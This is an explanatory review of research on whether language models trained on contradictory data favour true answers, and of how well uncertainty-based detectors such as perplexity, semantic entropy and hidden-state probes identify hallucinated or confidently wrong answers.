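| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 50.2% | 47.3% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 57.6% | 49.2% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 59.0% | 50.0% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 50.1% |

Pair accuracy suggested that the largest of these models favored truth by 37 points over chance, but its share was 9 points above chance. The smaller models' shares on the contradictory text are hard to interpret because they include so much leakage. Krestnikov considers the effect established only at 86 million parameters, where the two training texts gave almost the same result.

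The correct solution had no advantage when the false solutions followed one coherent rule. Its share on the contradictory text ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%. The share fell below 50% partly because the false solutions were slightly shorter on average, and each extra character adds surprisal. Among solutions of equal length, the share was between 46.7% and 49.3%. Pair accuracy also stayed close to 50% for most models, and it is a fair test here because each problem has only one false answer.

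A perfect compressor would give correct solutions a share of exactly 50%, however irregular the errors were. Cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text, and half the solutions in this text are wrong. A share of 59% adds about 0.024 bits per solution compared with matching the frequencies. If compressibility explains the excess, it must be because a real network has limits and may learn the regular, correct solutions better than the irregular errors.

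The measurements on the contradictory text also used problems from the training data. In another experiment, Krestnikov trained models on 500,000 solutions and tested them on about 2,500 new problems. With random errors, the model with 86 million parameters had a share of 45.5% among solutions of equal length. A comparison model trained only on correct solutions had 91.0%. Half of that is 45.5%, so the result is about what one would expect from a model that copies frequencies and makes as many mistakes as the comparison model. The share was clearly above 50% only for models with the Qwen3 design, at 56.8% with 418 million parameters and 54.9% with 474 million. A GPT-2-style model of nearly the same size, 413 million, had 50.1% in one run and 52.3% in another, and only the second was slightly above what copying frequencies would give. The design of the network may therefore matter as much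 as its size. Krestnikov reports that the effect also appeared in models with 1.12 to 3.08 billion parameters.

Users see a model's answers rather than its probabilities, and the answers were more often correct when the errors in the training data disagreed with one another. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote out solutions by always choosing the most probable next character, the one trained with random errors solved 52.8% of 500 problems and the one trained with coherent errors solved 35.6%. This gap can arise without any preference for truth, because if half the sources agree on the right answer and the other half disagree with one another, the right answer is the most common one. This may be why models trained on unreliable text often answer correctly, but it does not help with misconceptions that many people repeat in the same form.

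### Is compressibility the cause?

If compressibility produced the advantage over random errors, the advantage should grow as the errors become harder to describe. Krestnikov tested this with a "ladder" of four training texts, labelled 1, 4, 16 and 64. The first used a single false rule, and the false answers in each later text took more bits to describe. Which false answer a problem would get also remained unpredictable. At 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so it did not rise as the errors became harder to describe.

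If one compares the correct answer only with the one false answer that the training text used, the correct answer's share in the same models rises from 55.6% to 71.8% as the number of alternatives grows. This rise doesn't by itself confirm the theory, because the false answer's probability falls automatically as alternatives are added, just as it does in the pairwise test. Krestnikov concluded that the results don't support a graded relation between description length and preference, and kept only the contrast between random errors and a single coherent rule.

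The first rung of the ladder is an exception to this contrast. The errors there follow one false rule and the theory predicts no preference for the correct answer, but the correct answer's share was between 55.6% and 63.0% for all four model sizes. Two rules that look equally short may not be equally easy for a network to learn. If so, the length of a false rule isn't enough to predict whether the correct answer will have an advantage.

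A different experiment varied how predictable the errors were. It used multiplication problems, and each false answer was the correct product plus one of ten fixed amounts. When one digit of the problem determined the amount, the errors looked varied but followed a learnable pattern, and the correct answer's share fell below 50% in models of up to 3.08 billion parameters. When two or three digits determined the amount, the models learned the pattern less well, and the share moved back towards 50%.

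Even when the errors followed a learnable pattern, the models assigned more probability to the correct answer than to the false answer that fitted the pattern. In the model with 86 million parameters, the correct answer had roughly 41% of the total probability, the false answer that fitted the pattern had 12%, and other false answers had 47%. At 3.08 billion parameters, the correct answer had 63.8% of the combined probability of the correct answer and the fitting false one. The models may have become less sure of the correct product rather than adopted the false pattern. Krestnikov also notes that the training texts with learnable errors and those with random errors contained different problems, so models trained on them may have differed in skill.

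None of these experiments measures compression inside the network. Krestnikov did compress the solutions with gzip, but the differences were tiny. Correct solutions had a compression ratio of 6.15, compared with 6.10 for those with random errors, and with one false rule the ratios were 6.04 and 6.03. gzip can't detect a rule of algebra, so it is a poor stand-in for the description length in the theory. The gap was even larger for two false rules than for random errors. Across nine conditions, the gap in compressibility had a rank correlation of 0.67 with pair accuracy, but extra rules raise both numbers. When Krestnikov replaced pair accuracy with the correct answer's share in the experiments with one to ten false rules, the correlation was −0.90, though with only five points this could be chance. The latest version therefore presents compression as an interpretation of the results, not an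 established finding.

### Majorities and outside evidence

When truth and a coherent falsehood are equally easy to learn, a model favors whichever is more common in its training text. Krestnikov varied the proportion of correct solutions in the standard text for the smallest model. With one false rule, pair accuracy was 47.2% when half the solutions were correct, 27.8% when 40% were, 14.7% at 30% and 9.6% at 20%. Each problem has only one false answer, so splitting probability among several false answers can't distort these figures. A model trained mostly on one mistaken account predicts the mistake better than the truth, so a perplexity threshold based on that model would flag the truth as suspicious.

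Random errors gain less from being in the majority. This time, Krestnikov gave each problem one correct solution and one, two or four incorrect ones, and measured the share in models with 86 million parameters.

| Incorrect solutions per correct one | Share if the model copied frequencies | Measured share | Measured share, solutions of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 56.3% | 57.3% |
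| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 36.1% | 31.4% |

When errors outnumbered correct solutions four to one, the model gave the correct solution 1.5 to nearly 2 times the weight that its frequency would justify. This is some of the better evidence that scattered errors interfere with each other, although each condition had only two training runs. The errors together still received most of the probability. An earlier version of the paper made the stronger claim that a preference for truth survives when 90% of the solutions are wrong, based on pair accuracy remaining above 50%. But at that ratio, a model that simply copies frequencies would also favour the correct answer over each individual error whenever a problem has more than nine equally common errors.

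False theories usually conflict with observations, which might make them harder to compress. Krestnikov tested this in an earlier version of the paper with a false rule of multiplication, a × b = a × (b − 1). By this rule, 10 × 5 is 40, and the training text added that someone had counted 50 items. Such observations accompanied up to half of the problems. When tested on problems without observations, the models still had a pair accuracy of about 49%. Krestnikov attributes this to the discrepancy being regular. The false answer is always too low by *a*, so a model can learn the correction as one more rule. Giving each discrepancy its own ad hoc explanation didn't help either.

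Tasks in which a result had to pass a check in another area of mathematics had more effect. They raised pair accuracy against coherent errors from 47.2% to 70.9% in the smallest model and from 51.4% to 60.5% in the 86-million-parameter model. This suggests a false rule may lose its advantage when its consequences conflict with other text the model has to predict. But Krestnikov measured only pair accuracy in this experiment, and the effect may be smaller on the corrected measure.

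### From algebra to ordinary text

Unlike most writing, algebra has exact rules and possible errors that a computer can list. Krestnikov tried to extend the experiment to 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing the names of people, places and other entities. In the coherent version, each name always had the same replacement, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". In the random version, the replacement changed from one occurrence to the next.

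With coherent replacements, pair accuracy was between 45.9% and 48.7%, so the models did not favor the real paragraphs. With random replacements, it was about 70%. An earlier version of the paper counted this as a second demonstration that models favor truth over random errors. But there are far too many possible false paragraphs to list, and a model that copies frequencies would score close to 100%. The latest version reports the figure without interpreting it.

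Krestnikov then tested paragraphs with a single replaced name, for which the alternatives could be listed (2,764 on average). In models trained on unaltered Wikipedia text, the real name should have had nearly 100% of the probability, but it had between 1.7% and 5.6%, because the small probabilities of thousands of alternatives added up to more than that of the real name. The measure therefore can't show whether truth had an advantage in this setting. Another test mixed contradictory mathematics into ordinary web text. Its results are also pair accuracies, so it has the same problem as the random replacements. For factual prose, the experiments support only the finding that consistent falsehoods are as predictable as the truth when both are equally common.

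Krestnikov is the paper's only author, and no independent replication or published reply seems to exist, although the code and the results of individual runs are public. The experiments also leave out a regularity that real text may have, which is that true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) trained a one-layer model on data with this regularity. The model came to represent true and false statements differently, because the distinction helped it to predict what followed. A reliable encyclopedia and an unreliable forum differ in this way over many pages, but Krestnikov's correct and incorrect solutions come in the same format, with nothing around them to indicate which source is more reliable.

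## Detecting invented answers from a model's own uncertainty

Krestnikov's models spread probability over many wrong answers when the errors in their training text were inconsistent with one another. Something similar happens when a user asks a chatbot about something its training data barely covered. The chatbot will usually still give a name or a date, but it picks at random from several that are about equally likely. A detector can look for this spread without knowing the right answer, using only the model's own probabilities or several answers to the same question.

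### Token probabilities and the problem of wording

The simplest detector uses the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens in its answer. It either averages the tokens' surprisal, which amounts to computing the answer's perplexity, or takes the lowest probability. Suppose a model answers "The war ended in 1847", giving the year a probability of 0.15 and each of the other four words 0.95. The lowest probability is 0.15 and the perplexity is 1.52. If the year also had a probability of 0.95, the perplexity would be 1.05.

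Both scores also respond to doubts about wording. Suppose that a model answers a question about the capital of France ten times, with "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times and "France's capital Paris" three times. If these shares match the model's probabilities, no answer has a probability above 0.4, although the model never wavers about the city. The entropy over the three strings, using natural logarithms, is

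$$-(0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 1.09 \text{ nats}$$

All ten answers mean the same thing, so the entropy over meanings is zero. If the answers had been Paris, Lyon and Marseille in the same proportions, the entropy over strings would still have been 1.09 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the entropy over meanings would have been the same. Only the entropy over meanings distinguishes a model that rewords one answer from one that is guessing.

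### Semantic entropy, step by step

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into an algorithm:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question, with the usual random choice of tokens, and record the probability of each answer.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.
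3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and rescale the sums so that they total 1.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

$$SE = -\sum_i P(C_i) \ln P(C_i)$$

Here *P(Cᵢ)* is the rescaled probability of group *i*. In their main experiments, Farquhar and colleagues used another language model, GPT-3.5, to judge whether one answer entailed another. They also averaged each answer's log-probability over its tokens, because longer answers would otherwise tend to contribute more to the entropy. They acknowledge that this averaging has little theoretical justification.

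One of Farquhar and colleagues' examples is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. A model sometimes gave the correct answer, a protein variant called KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. If six of ten equally probable answers named G12C and four named G12D, the semantic entropy would be 0.67 nats, however the model worded them. The researchers call wrong answers that vary between random samples "confabulations", and they don't expect the method to catch an error that the model repeats every time.

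Requiring entailment in both directions can separate answers that a reader would treat as the same. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in others. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the algorithm formed two groups and reported uncertainty about a correct answer.

### From 0.79 in 2024 to lower scores on newer models

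Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions: trivia, general knowledge, biology and medicine, Google searches, and arithmetic word problems. They withheld the background passages that come with some of these questions because the models made too few mistakes when given them. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790. The AUROC was 0.691 for ordinary entropy over strings, computed from token probabilities, 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true, and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's internal states.

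These models are old, and later studies disagree about how well the result carries over. On Falcon 7B, one of the original models, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) reports AUROCs for semantic entropy from 0.665 on general knowledge to 0.831 on biology and medicine. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using four newer models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. On question answering, semantic entropy scored only 0.59 to 0.66, while the perplexity of a single answer scored 0.67 to 0.76 and did better on all four models. *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.825 for the best run of a detector that combined it with 30 other signals.

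Li and colleagues drew five answers per question instead of ten and included multiple-choice questions, where wording hardly varies and grouping by meaning therefore has little effect. These differences may explain part of the gap. The newer models also seem to repeat the same answer more often. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on seven tasks. Depending on the task, all the sampled answers fell into one group for 39% to 99% of the questions that led to false answers. Semantic entropy is zero in these cases. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC of semantic entropy was between 0.48 and 0.62.

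Part of this poor result comes from how Pawar and colleagues grouped the answers. They grouped them by the similarity of their numerical representations instead of by whether they entailed each other, and two answers that differ only in a year or one digit of an amount can have almost identical representations. A variant that keeps the degrees of similarity instead of sorting answers into groups raised GPT-5.4's score from 0.49 to 0.75 on financial summaries and from 0.50 to 0.77 on amounts read from handwritten cheques. The grouping had therefore discarded variation that was present in the answers.

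A model's answers can also differ between draws when a question has several correct answers. In one question set, the accepted answers for the number of jurors in a criminal trial are 6, 7, 12 and 15, because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

### Using the whole distribution of token entropies

Sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) try to get more information from a single answer. They compute the entropy of the model's distribution over the next token at each position, so an answer of 40 tokens yields 40 entropies. Perplexity and similar scores average over the whole answer, which can hide a single position with high uncertainty.

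Their score first needs a reference distribution *F*, which they build by pooling token entropies from many answers. *F(h)* is the share of the pooled entropies that are no higher than *h*. The score for a new answer combines its mean entropy with its highest:

$$CES = \sqrt{F(h_{\text{mean}}) \cdot F(h_{\text{max}})}$$

If an answer's mean entropy is higher than 70% of the reference values and its maximum is higher than 98%, the score is the square root of 0.7 × 0.98, or 0.83. The reference values can come from answers known to be correct or, if errors are rare, from unlabelled answers.

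Villani and colleagues ran 80 experiments, pairing each of ten models with eight question sets. The entropies of true and false answers had differently shaped distributions in all 80, even after they removed the difference in means. But the overall difference between the distributions was small, and the gain in detection was even smaller. In the detailed results for Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, the new score ranged from 0.57 to 0.79 and stayed within about 0.02 of plain perplexity on every question set. It beat perplexity in ten of the 16 comparisons and lost in six. They also tested the score on the same 500 answers they had used to build the reference distribution, so its small lead might not hold on new questions.

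On GPT-4o mini, plain perplexity did better than semantic entropy on all eight question sets, scoring 0.60 to 0.75 against 0.53 to 0.65. Li and colleagues found the same order, which is the reverse of the one found in 2024. Correcting for wording still makes sense in principle, but it doesn't reliably make up for what sampling and grouping lose.

### How labels and length inflate the scores

An AUROC depends on which answers a study counts as false. Many studies have used ROUGE to decide this. ROUGE measures word overlap with a reference answer and was originally developed for summaries. An answer counts as false if it scores below 0.3. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is the city of Paris", only one of the nine words matches, so the correct answer scores 0.2 and counts as false.

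In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each of 200 answers, chosen to include cases where ROUGE and a language model acting as judge disagreed. Only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as false were false, compared with 74% for the language model. Each method caught 96% of the false answers, so ROUGE's mistakes were mostly correct answers marked as false. The selection makes ROUGE look worse than it would on ordinary answers. ROUGE consistently scored answers of more than 100 tokens below the threshold for a correct answer, whether or not they were right, so any detector that responds to length will seem to find errors when ROUGE is used to evaluate it.

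Janiak and colleagues then rescored existing detectors with the language model's labels. The results here are AUROCs for models given no example answers.

| Detector and model | Question set | ROUGE labels | Language model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Mistral 7B | Google searches | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy, Mistral 7B | Google searches | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | Average of three | 0.715 | 0.725 |
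| Semantic entropy, Llama 3.1 8B | Average of three | 0.751 | 0.760 |

The score in the first row fell 31% from the original 0.852. The paper gives the fall as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. The inflation also depends on the model. For Llama, better labels slightly raised both detectors' averages.

False answers tend to be longer, so even with better labels, answer length predicts errors almost as well as semantic entropy does, at least on short factual questions. When the prompts contained five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.721 for Llama and 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.773 and 0.732 for semantic entropy. If a detector doesn't clearly beat answer length, its accuracy is little evidence that it measures the model's uncertainty.

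Studies also disagree about how to count "I don't know". Janiak and colleagues treat a refusal as a hallucination, while Li and colleagues leave refusals out. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), seven uncertainty-based detectors gave admissions of ignorance an average hallucination score of 0.61, compared with 0.43 to 0.54 for errors stated without any such warning. A detector can therefore score well by flagging answers in which the model has already told the user it is unsure.

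Some test sets even reveal the answer. Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, found that four of six test sets put both a correct and a false answer into the model's prompt. On one of them, HaluEval, a program that compared only the wording of the two answers had an AUROC of 0.98 without using a language model. Their own detector, which reads a model's internal states, scored 0.96 on the same test set, but only 0.62 when the model wrote its answers freely.

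### Detectors that learn from labelled errors

Several of the best-performing detectors are probes, small classifiers that learn to tell true answers from false ones using the model's hidden states (the internal numbers it computes for each token) rather than its output probabilities. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves, in an idealised setting, that a detector can succeed if it is shown both correct statements and labelled false ones, but faces a problem known to be very hard if it is shown only correct statements.

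But such a detector may learn only what errors look like in one dataset. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained their probe on each of six datasets in turn and tested it on all six. After training on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, it scored 0.80 on HaluBench and 0.52 on RAGTruth, a set of responses based on retrieved documents. After training on RAGTruth, it scored 0.31 on HaluBench, which means it usually ranked true answers as more suspicious than false ones. Farquhar and colleagues had earlier found that their own trained classifier did worse on unfamiliar questions, and they present semantic entropy as having the advantage that it needs no training.

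Detectors also do worse in a language they weren't trained on. In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) trained detectors on hidden states, attention patterns and token probabilities from six models, using 772 questions in matching English and Arabic versions. The best AUROC was 0.83 (for Aya) when training and testing were both in English, and 0.79 (for Ministral) when both were in Arabic. Moving a detector from one language to the other lowered AUROC for every model, though less for Aya and Phi-4-mini, which represent the two languages more similarly.

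Part of the difficulty also affects plain probability detectors. Arabic tokens had systematically lower probabilities than English ones, which Alansari and colleagues attribute to Arabic's complex word forms. A threshold set on English answers would therefore flag too many Arabic ones. For the transfer tests, the researchers rescaled the measurements separately for each language, because a scale fitted to English would have distorted the Arabic measurements.

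### Long answers

Semantic entropy suits answers that make a single claim. Two biographies of the same person will almost never entail each other, because one may mention a degree and the other a marriage. The algorithm would therefore put them in different groups even if both were accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues split a biography into separate claims. For each claim, a language model writes questions to which the claim would be the answer. The original model then answers each question three times without seeing the biography, and they compute the semantic entropy of the three answers together with the original claim. The claim's score is the average over its questions. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, this method beat two others based on asking GPT-4 whether a claim was true. The method requires several extra questions and answers for every claim, and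 a claim that is garbled in the splitting step will get a meaningless score.

Evidence on other long texts is thin and less encouraging. Pawar and colleagues wrote 30 multi-part questions about regulatory filings. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 on GPT-5.4's answers, and the best of 13 detectors had 0.73, but 30 questions are too few to rank detectors. They couldn't compute an AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B because it gave no fully correct answers. In tests by Li and colleagues, perplexity scored only 0.54 to 0.64 on one-sentence summaries of news articles.

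The two large benchmarks report different results for answers based on retrieved documents, although both use RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu state that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it, but their results include a 0.39 and a 0.78. Li and colleagues report 0.62 to 0.74 for perplexity and up to 0.84 for a probe. A likely reason for the difference is that Li and colleagues had each model write its own answers, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu seem to have used RAGTruth's existing responses and human labels. If so, their models were scoring text written by other models, and a low probability needn't mean that the model that wrote the answer was guessing.

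### After training on human feedback

Pretraining rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, which favors well-calibrated probabilities. Developers then usually train the model further on human feedback, which raises the probability of answers that people rate highly but does nothing to keep probabilities in line with frequencies. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the model's probabilities matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions closely after pretraining, but much less closely after post-training.

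Poor calibration doesn't necessarily make a detector worse. Suppose post-training raises a model's probability for its preferred answer from 0.6 to 0.9 on a hard question and from 0.8 to 0.97 on an easier one. Both probabilities may now be too high, but the hard question still has the lower one, so the AUROC of a probability score stays the same. A threshold chosen before post-training would no longer work, however.

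Post-training can do more harm to methods that count disagreements between sampled answers. When a model gives its preferred answer with probability 0.6 on one question and 0.8 on another, ten independent samples all give that answer 0.6% of the time on the first and 11% on the second. After post-training, these chances rise to 35% and 74%. Semantic entropy is then often zero for both questions, and in that case ten samples don't show which one is harder. This may be one reason Pawar and colleagues found many questions where all the sampled answers fell into a single group, though they didn't test models before and after post-training.

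More random sampling can bring some of the variation back, but no setting suits every task. Pawar and colleagues varied the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable as it rises. On questions that require combining several facts, raising it from 0.5 to 1.2 increased the average AUROC of their trained detectors from 0.63 to 0.71. On ambiguous questions, the same change lowered it from 0.70 to 0.46.

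### When a service hides the probabilities

Companies that sell access to a model often return only its text, or very few probabilities. The "discrete" variant of semantic entropy doesn't need probabilities. It uses the share of answers in each group, as in the Paris example, instead of the sum of their probabilities. This reduces accuracy only slightly. In the Falcon 7B results from *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, the two variants differ by at most 0.013 on any of five question sets. Farquhar and colleagues used the discrete variant for GPT-4, whose probabilities were not available at the time.

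Asking the model to state its confidence takes less compute but is less accurate. In tests by Li and colleagues, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.68 on question answering. Another option is to compute the answer's entropy with a second, open model. Pesaranghader and Li warn in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) that this measures the second model's uncertainty, which can differ from the first's because the two models differ in knowledge or style.

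Some detectors need more probabilities than a model's service returns. GPT-5.4's service returned the probability of the chosen token but not those of the alternatives, so Pawar and colleagues couldn't compute the entropy at each position. Their TopK score normally adds this entropy to a measure of how much the model's confidence varies between samples. For GPT-5.4 they could use only the variation, but TopK still reached 0.56 to 0.81 and was the best of the 13 detectors on three of the seven tasks.

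### How close the best signals come to checking facts

The broadest current comparison is by Li and colleagues. Each range below covers the four main models, which have 3 to 14 billion parameters. The last column uses the highest score from any detector for each model.

| Task | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | Best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.67–0.76 | 0.59–0.66 | 0.78–0.82 |
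| Answers from retrieved documents | 0.62–0.74 | 0.51–0.61 | 0.70–0.84 |
| Summaries | 0.54–0.64 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.67–0.70 |
| Mathematics | 0.63–0.78 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Program code | 0.54–0.68 | 0.57–0.67 | 0.65–0.77 |
| Calls to software tools | 0.66–0.83 | 0.60–0.63 (two models) | 0.88–0.93 |

The scores in the last column are optimistic because the best detector was chosen after the results were known. On question answering, retrieved documents and tool calls, the best detector always used hidden states, which users of a commercial service can't see. Among detectors limited to text and probabilities, the highest score on question answering was between 0.71 and 0.77, depending on the model. For GPT-5.4, the best detector on each of Pawar and colleagues' tasks scored between 0.67 and 0.81.

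A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 can still miss most false answers. Suppose the scores of true and false answers follow two bell curves of equal width, and the threshold is set so that the detector wrongly flags 5% of true answers. It would then catch about 32% of the false answers, while a detector with an AUROC of 0.7 would catch about 18%. If 200 of 1,000 answers are false, the better detector would flag 65 of them along with 40 correct answers, and miss 135.

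Checking an answer against a reliable source does much better. In the human study by Janiak and colleagues, the language model that compared answers with a reference caught 96% of the false ones, even though the sample included many disputed cases. However, about a quarter of the answers it flagged were correct. An uncertainty score is computed without a reference, so it can only show which answers are most likely to be worth checking this way.

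## Errors that models state with high confidence

A detector based on surprisal can only catch errors to which the model assigns low probability. The more often a model gives false answers a high probability, the more errors any such detector will miss. Some confident errors come from training data that repeats a misconception or consistently follows a false rule. Others occur on questions that the model usually answers correctly.

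### Wrong answers to questions a model can answer

*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak et al., 2025) and its successor *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025), which has several of the same authors, looked for errors that models make confidently even though they know the answer. The researchers first tested which trivia questions and Google searches each model could answer. The model saw three solved examples and then answered each question six times, once by always choosing the most probable token and five times by random sampling at a temperature of 0.5. The researchers counted the model as knowing the answer if all six attempts matched the answer key. By this measure, the three main models in *HACK*, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, knew the answers to about two thirds of the trivia questions and one third of the searches.

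The researchers then asked the known questions again with a different introduction and only one solved example. In one introduction, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, a student called Bob only needs to pass a hard test. Others ask for accurate answers. In *HACK*, 3.7% to 13.9% of the answers were now wrong, depending on the model, question set and introduction. One version of Llama had given the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt asked it to be truthful and accurate.

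Six correct answers are weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem, because sampling at a temperature of 0.5 favours the most probable answer. If a model gives the right one-token answer a probability of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.3, these become about 0.84 and 0.16 at that temperature, and all five samples are correct 43% of the time. Some of the "known" answers may therefore have been fairly uncertain from the start.

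Simhi and colleagues checked their classification by adding a correction to the model's hidden states. The correction was the average difference between the hidden states for correct and wrong answers. On trivia questions, it fixed 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, but only 5% to 7% of the errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. The two groups differ, although the correction left most errors in both unchanged.

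### How certain is "certain"?

Both papers measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the first token of the answer, the gap between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy, which is low when sampled answers agree in meaning. For each measure, they chose the threshold *t* that minimised the number of misplaced answers:

$$T^* = \arg\min_t \left[\#\{\text{wrong answers with certainty} > t\} + \#\{\text{correct answers with certainty} < t\}\right]$$

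For example, suppose four wrong answers have certainties of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, and four correct ones have 0.3, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.95. Any threshold between 0.5 and 0.7 misclassifies only two answers, the wrong one at 0.9 and the correct one at 0.3. One of the four wrong answers, or 25%, therefore counts as certain. The researchers set the threshold using equal numbers of wrong and correct answers. Using the natural proportions, in which errors are rare, would have lowered the threshold, and more errors would have counted as certain.

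*Trust Me, I'm Wrong* found that 10% to 40% of errors on known questions were above the threshold, and *HACK* found 9% to 43%. These are the results in *HACK* for Mistral 7B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

| Certainty measure | Base model, trivia | Base model, searches | Tuned model, trivia | Tuned model, searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of first token | 17.6% | 39.6% | 22.4% | 28.7% |
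| Gap between top two tokens | 18.1% | 42.1% | 21.8% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 11.2% | 20.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |

The percentages refer only to errors on questions the model had passed. The base model got about 5% of its known trivia questions and 9% of its known searches wrong, so confident errors, by the first measure, made up roughly 1% and 4% of its answers to them. The results don't cover questions the model could never answer or had learned a false answer to.

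"Certain" also means only that an answer scored above a threshold, which can be low. Simhi and colleagues give six examples of confident errors. In the three from base models, the first token had a probability of 0.31, 0.42 and 0.49. In the three from tuned models, it was 0.89, 0.98 and 0.99, which is closer to what "certain" ordinarily means. For Mistral, about a fifth of the errors had a probability of at least 0.5 before tuning, and about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9 after tuning.

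Two of the six examples are arguably correct answers. Asked for the measure of the number of species in an area, one model answered "species richness", which is the standard term in ecology, but the key lists "biodiversity". Another named Molly Parker as the mother in *Lost in Space*. She played the part in the 2018 remake, but the key lists June Lockhart, from the original series. Correct answers that are missing from the key are especially likely to have high certainty, so they inflate the number of high-certainty errors the papers report. In *HACK*, a manual check of 40 supposed errors found only one that was essentially correct but didn't match the key's wording. However, the check compared answers with the key, so it couldn't reveal gaps in the key.

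One argument that confident errors aren't random noise is that they recur when the prompt's introduction changes. Of the trivia questions that Llama got wrong with high confidence under at least one of two introductions, 27% had confident errors under both. The overlap was 3.6% for random samples of errors of the same size. However, the least certain errors also had an overlap of 18%, and some recurring errors could be correct answers missing from the answer key, which would be marked wrong under any introduction.

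The reverse mistake, a correct answer with low certainty, was also common in both papers. It can be the bigger problem in practice because correct answers far outnumber errors on known questions. For Mistral on trivia questions with the child's introduction, Simhi and colleagues counted 18,916 correct answers and 691 errors. If a certainty threshold flagged 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct answers, it would flag 553 errors and about 1,890 correct answers. Lowering the threshold would flag fewer correct answers but miss more errors.

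### Recall without truth

Some confident errors may come from a strong association between a name and a wrong answer. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may give Chicago as his birthplace instead of Honolulu. If a model has learned almost nothing about a person, it may pick any plausible city. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) call the first kind of error "associated" and the second "unassociated".

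One study tested Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and dates of birth. To classify a wrong answer, the researchers blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, the error counted as associated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated.

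The next table shows how well several signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers, as AUROCs.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
| Classifier trained on the last token's hidden state | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |

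The probability of the answer distinguished associated errors from correct answers no better than chance. The hidden states for these errors also largely overlapped with those for correct answers, while those for unassociated errors formed a separate cluster. Cheang and colleagues conclude that a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something it has learned, not whether the answer is true.

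A good overall score can hide this failure. With Llama's mix of errors, the AUROC for answer probability would be 0.16 × 0.49 + 0.84 × 0.86, or about 0.80, even though answer probability can't detect associated errors. The mix also depends on how famous the subject is. Among the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, 1% of Llama's answers were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors. Among those with the most page views, 14% were associated errors and 34% were unassociated errors, so nearly three in ten errors about the best-known people were associated errors.

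The way the researchers defined the categories probably explains part of the gap. Blocking a name changes the probabilities most when the model had concentrated them on a few answers, so selecting errors by the size of that change tends to select confident ones. It isn't surprising that confidence then fails to identify them. But the researchers found the same overlap between associated errors and correct answers when they disturbed other parts of the computation, which they hadn't used to define the categories.

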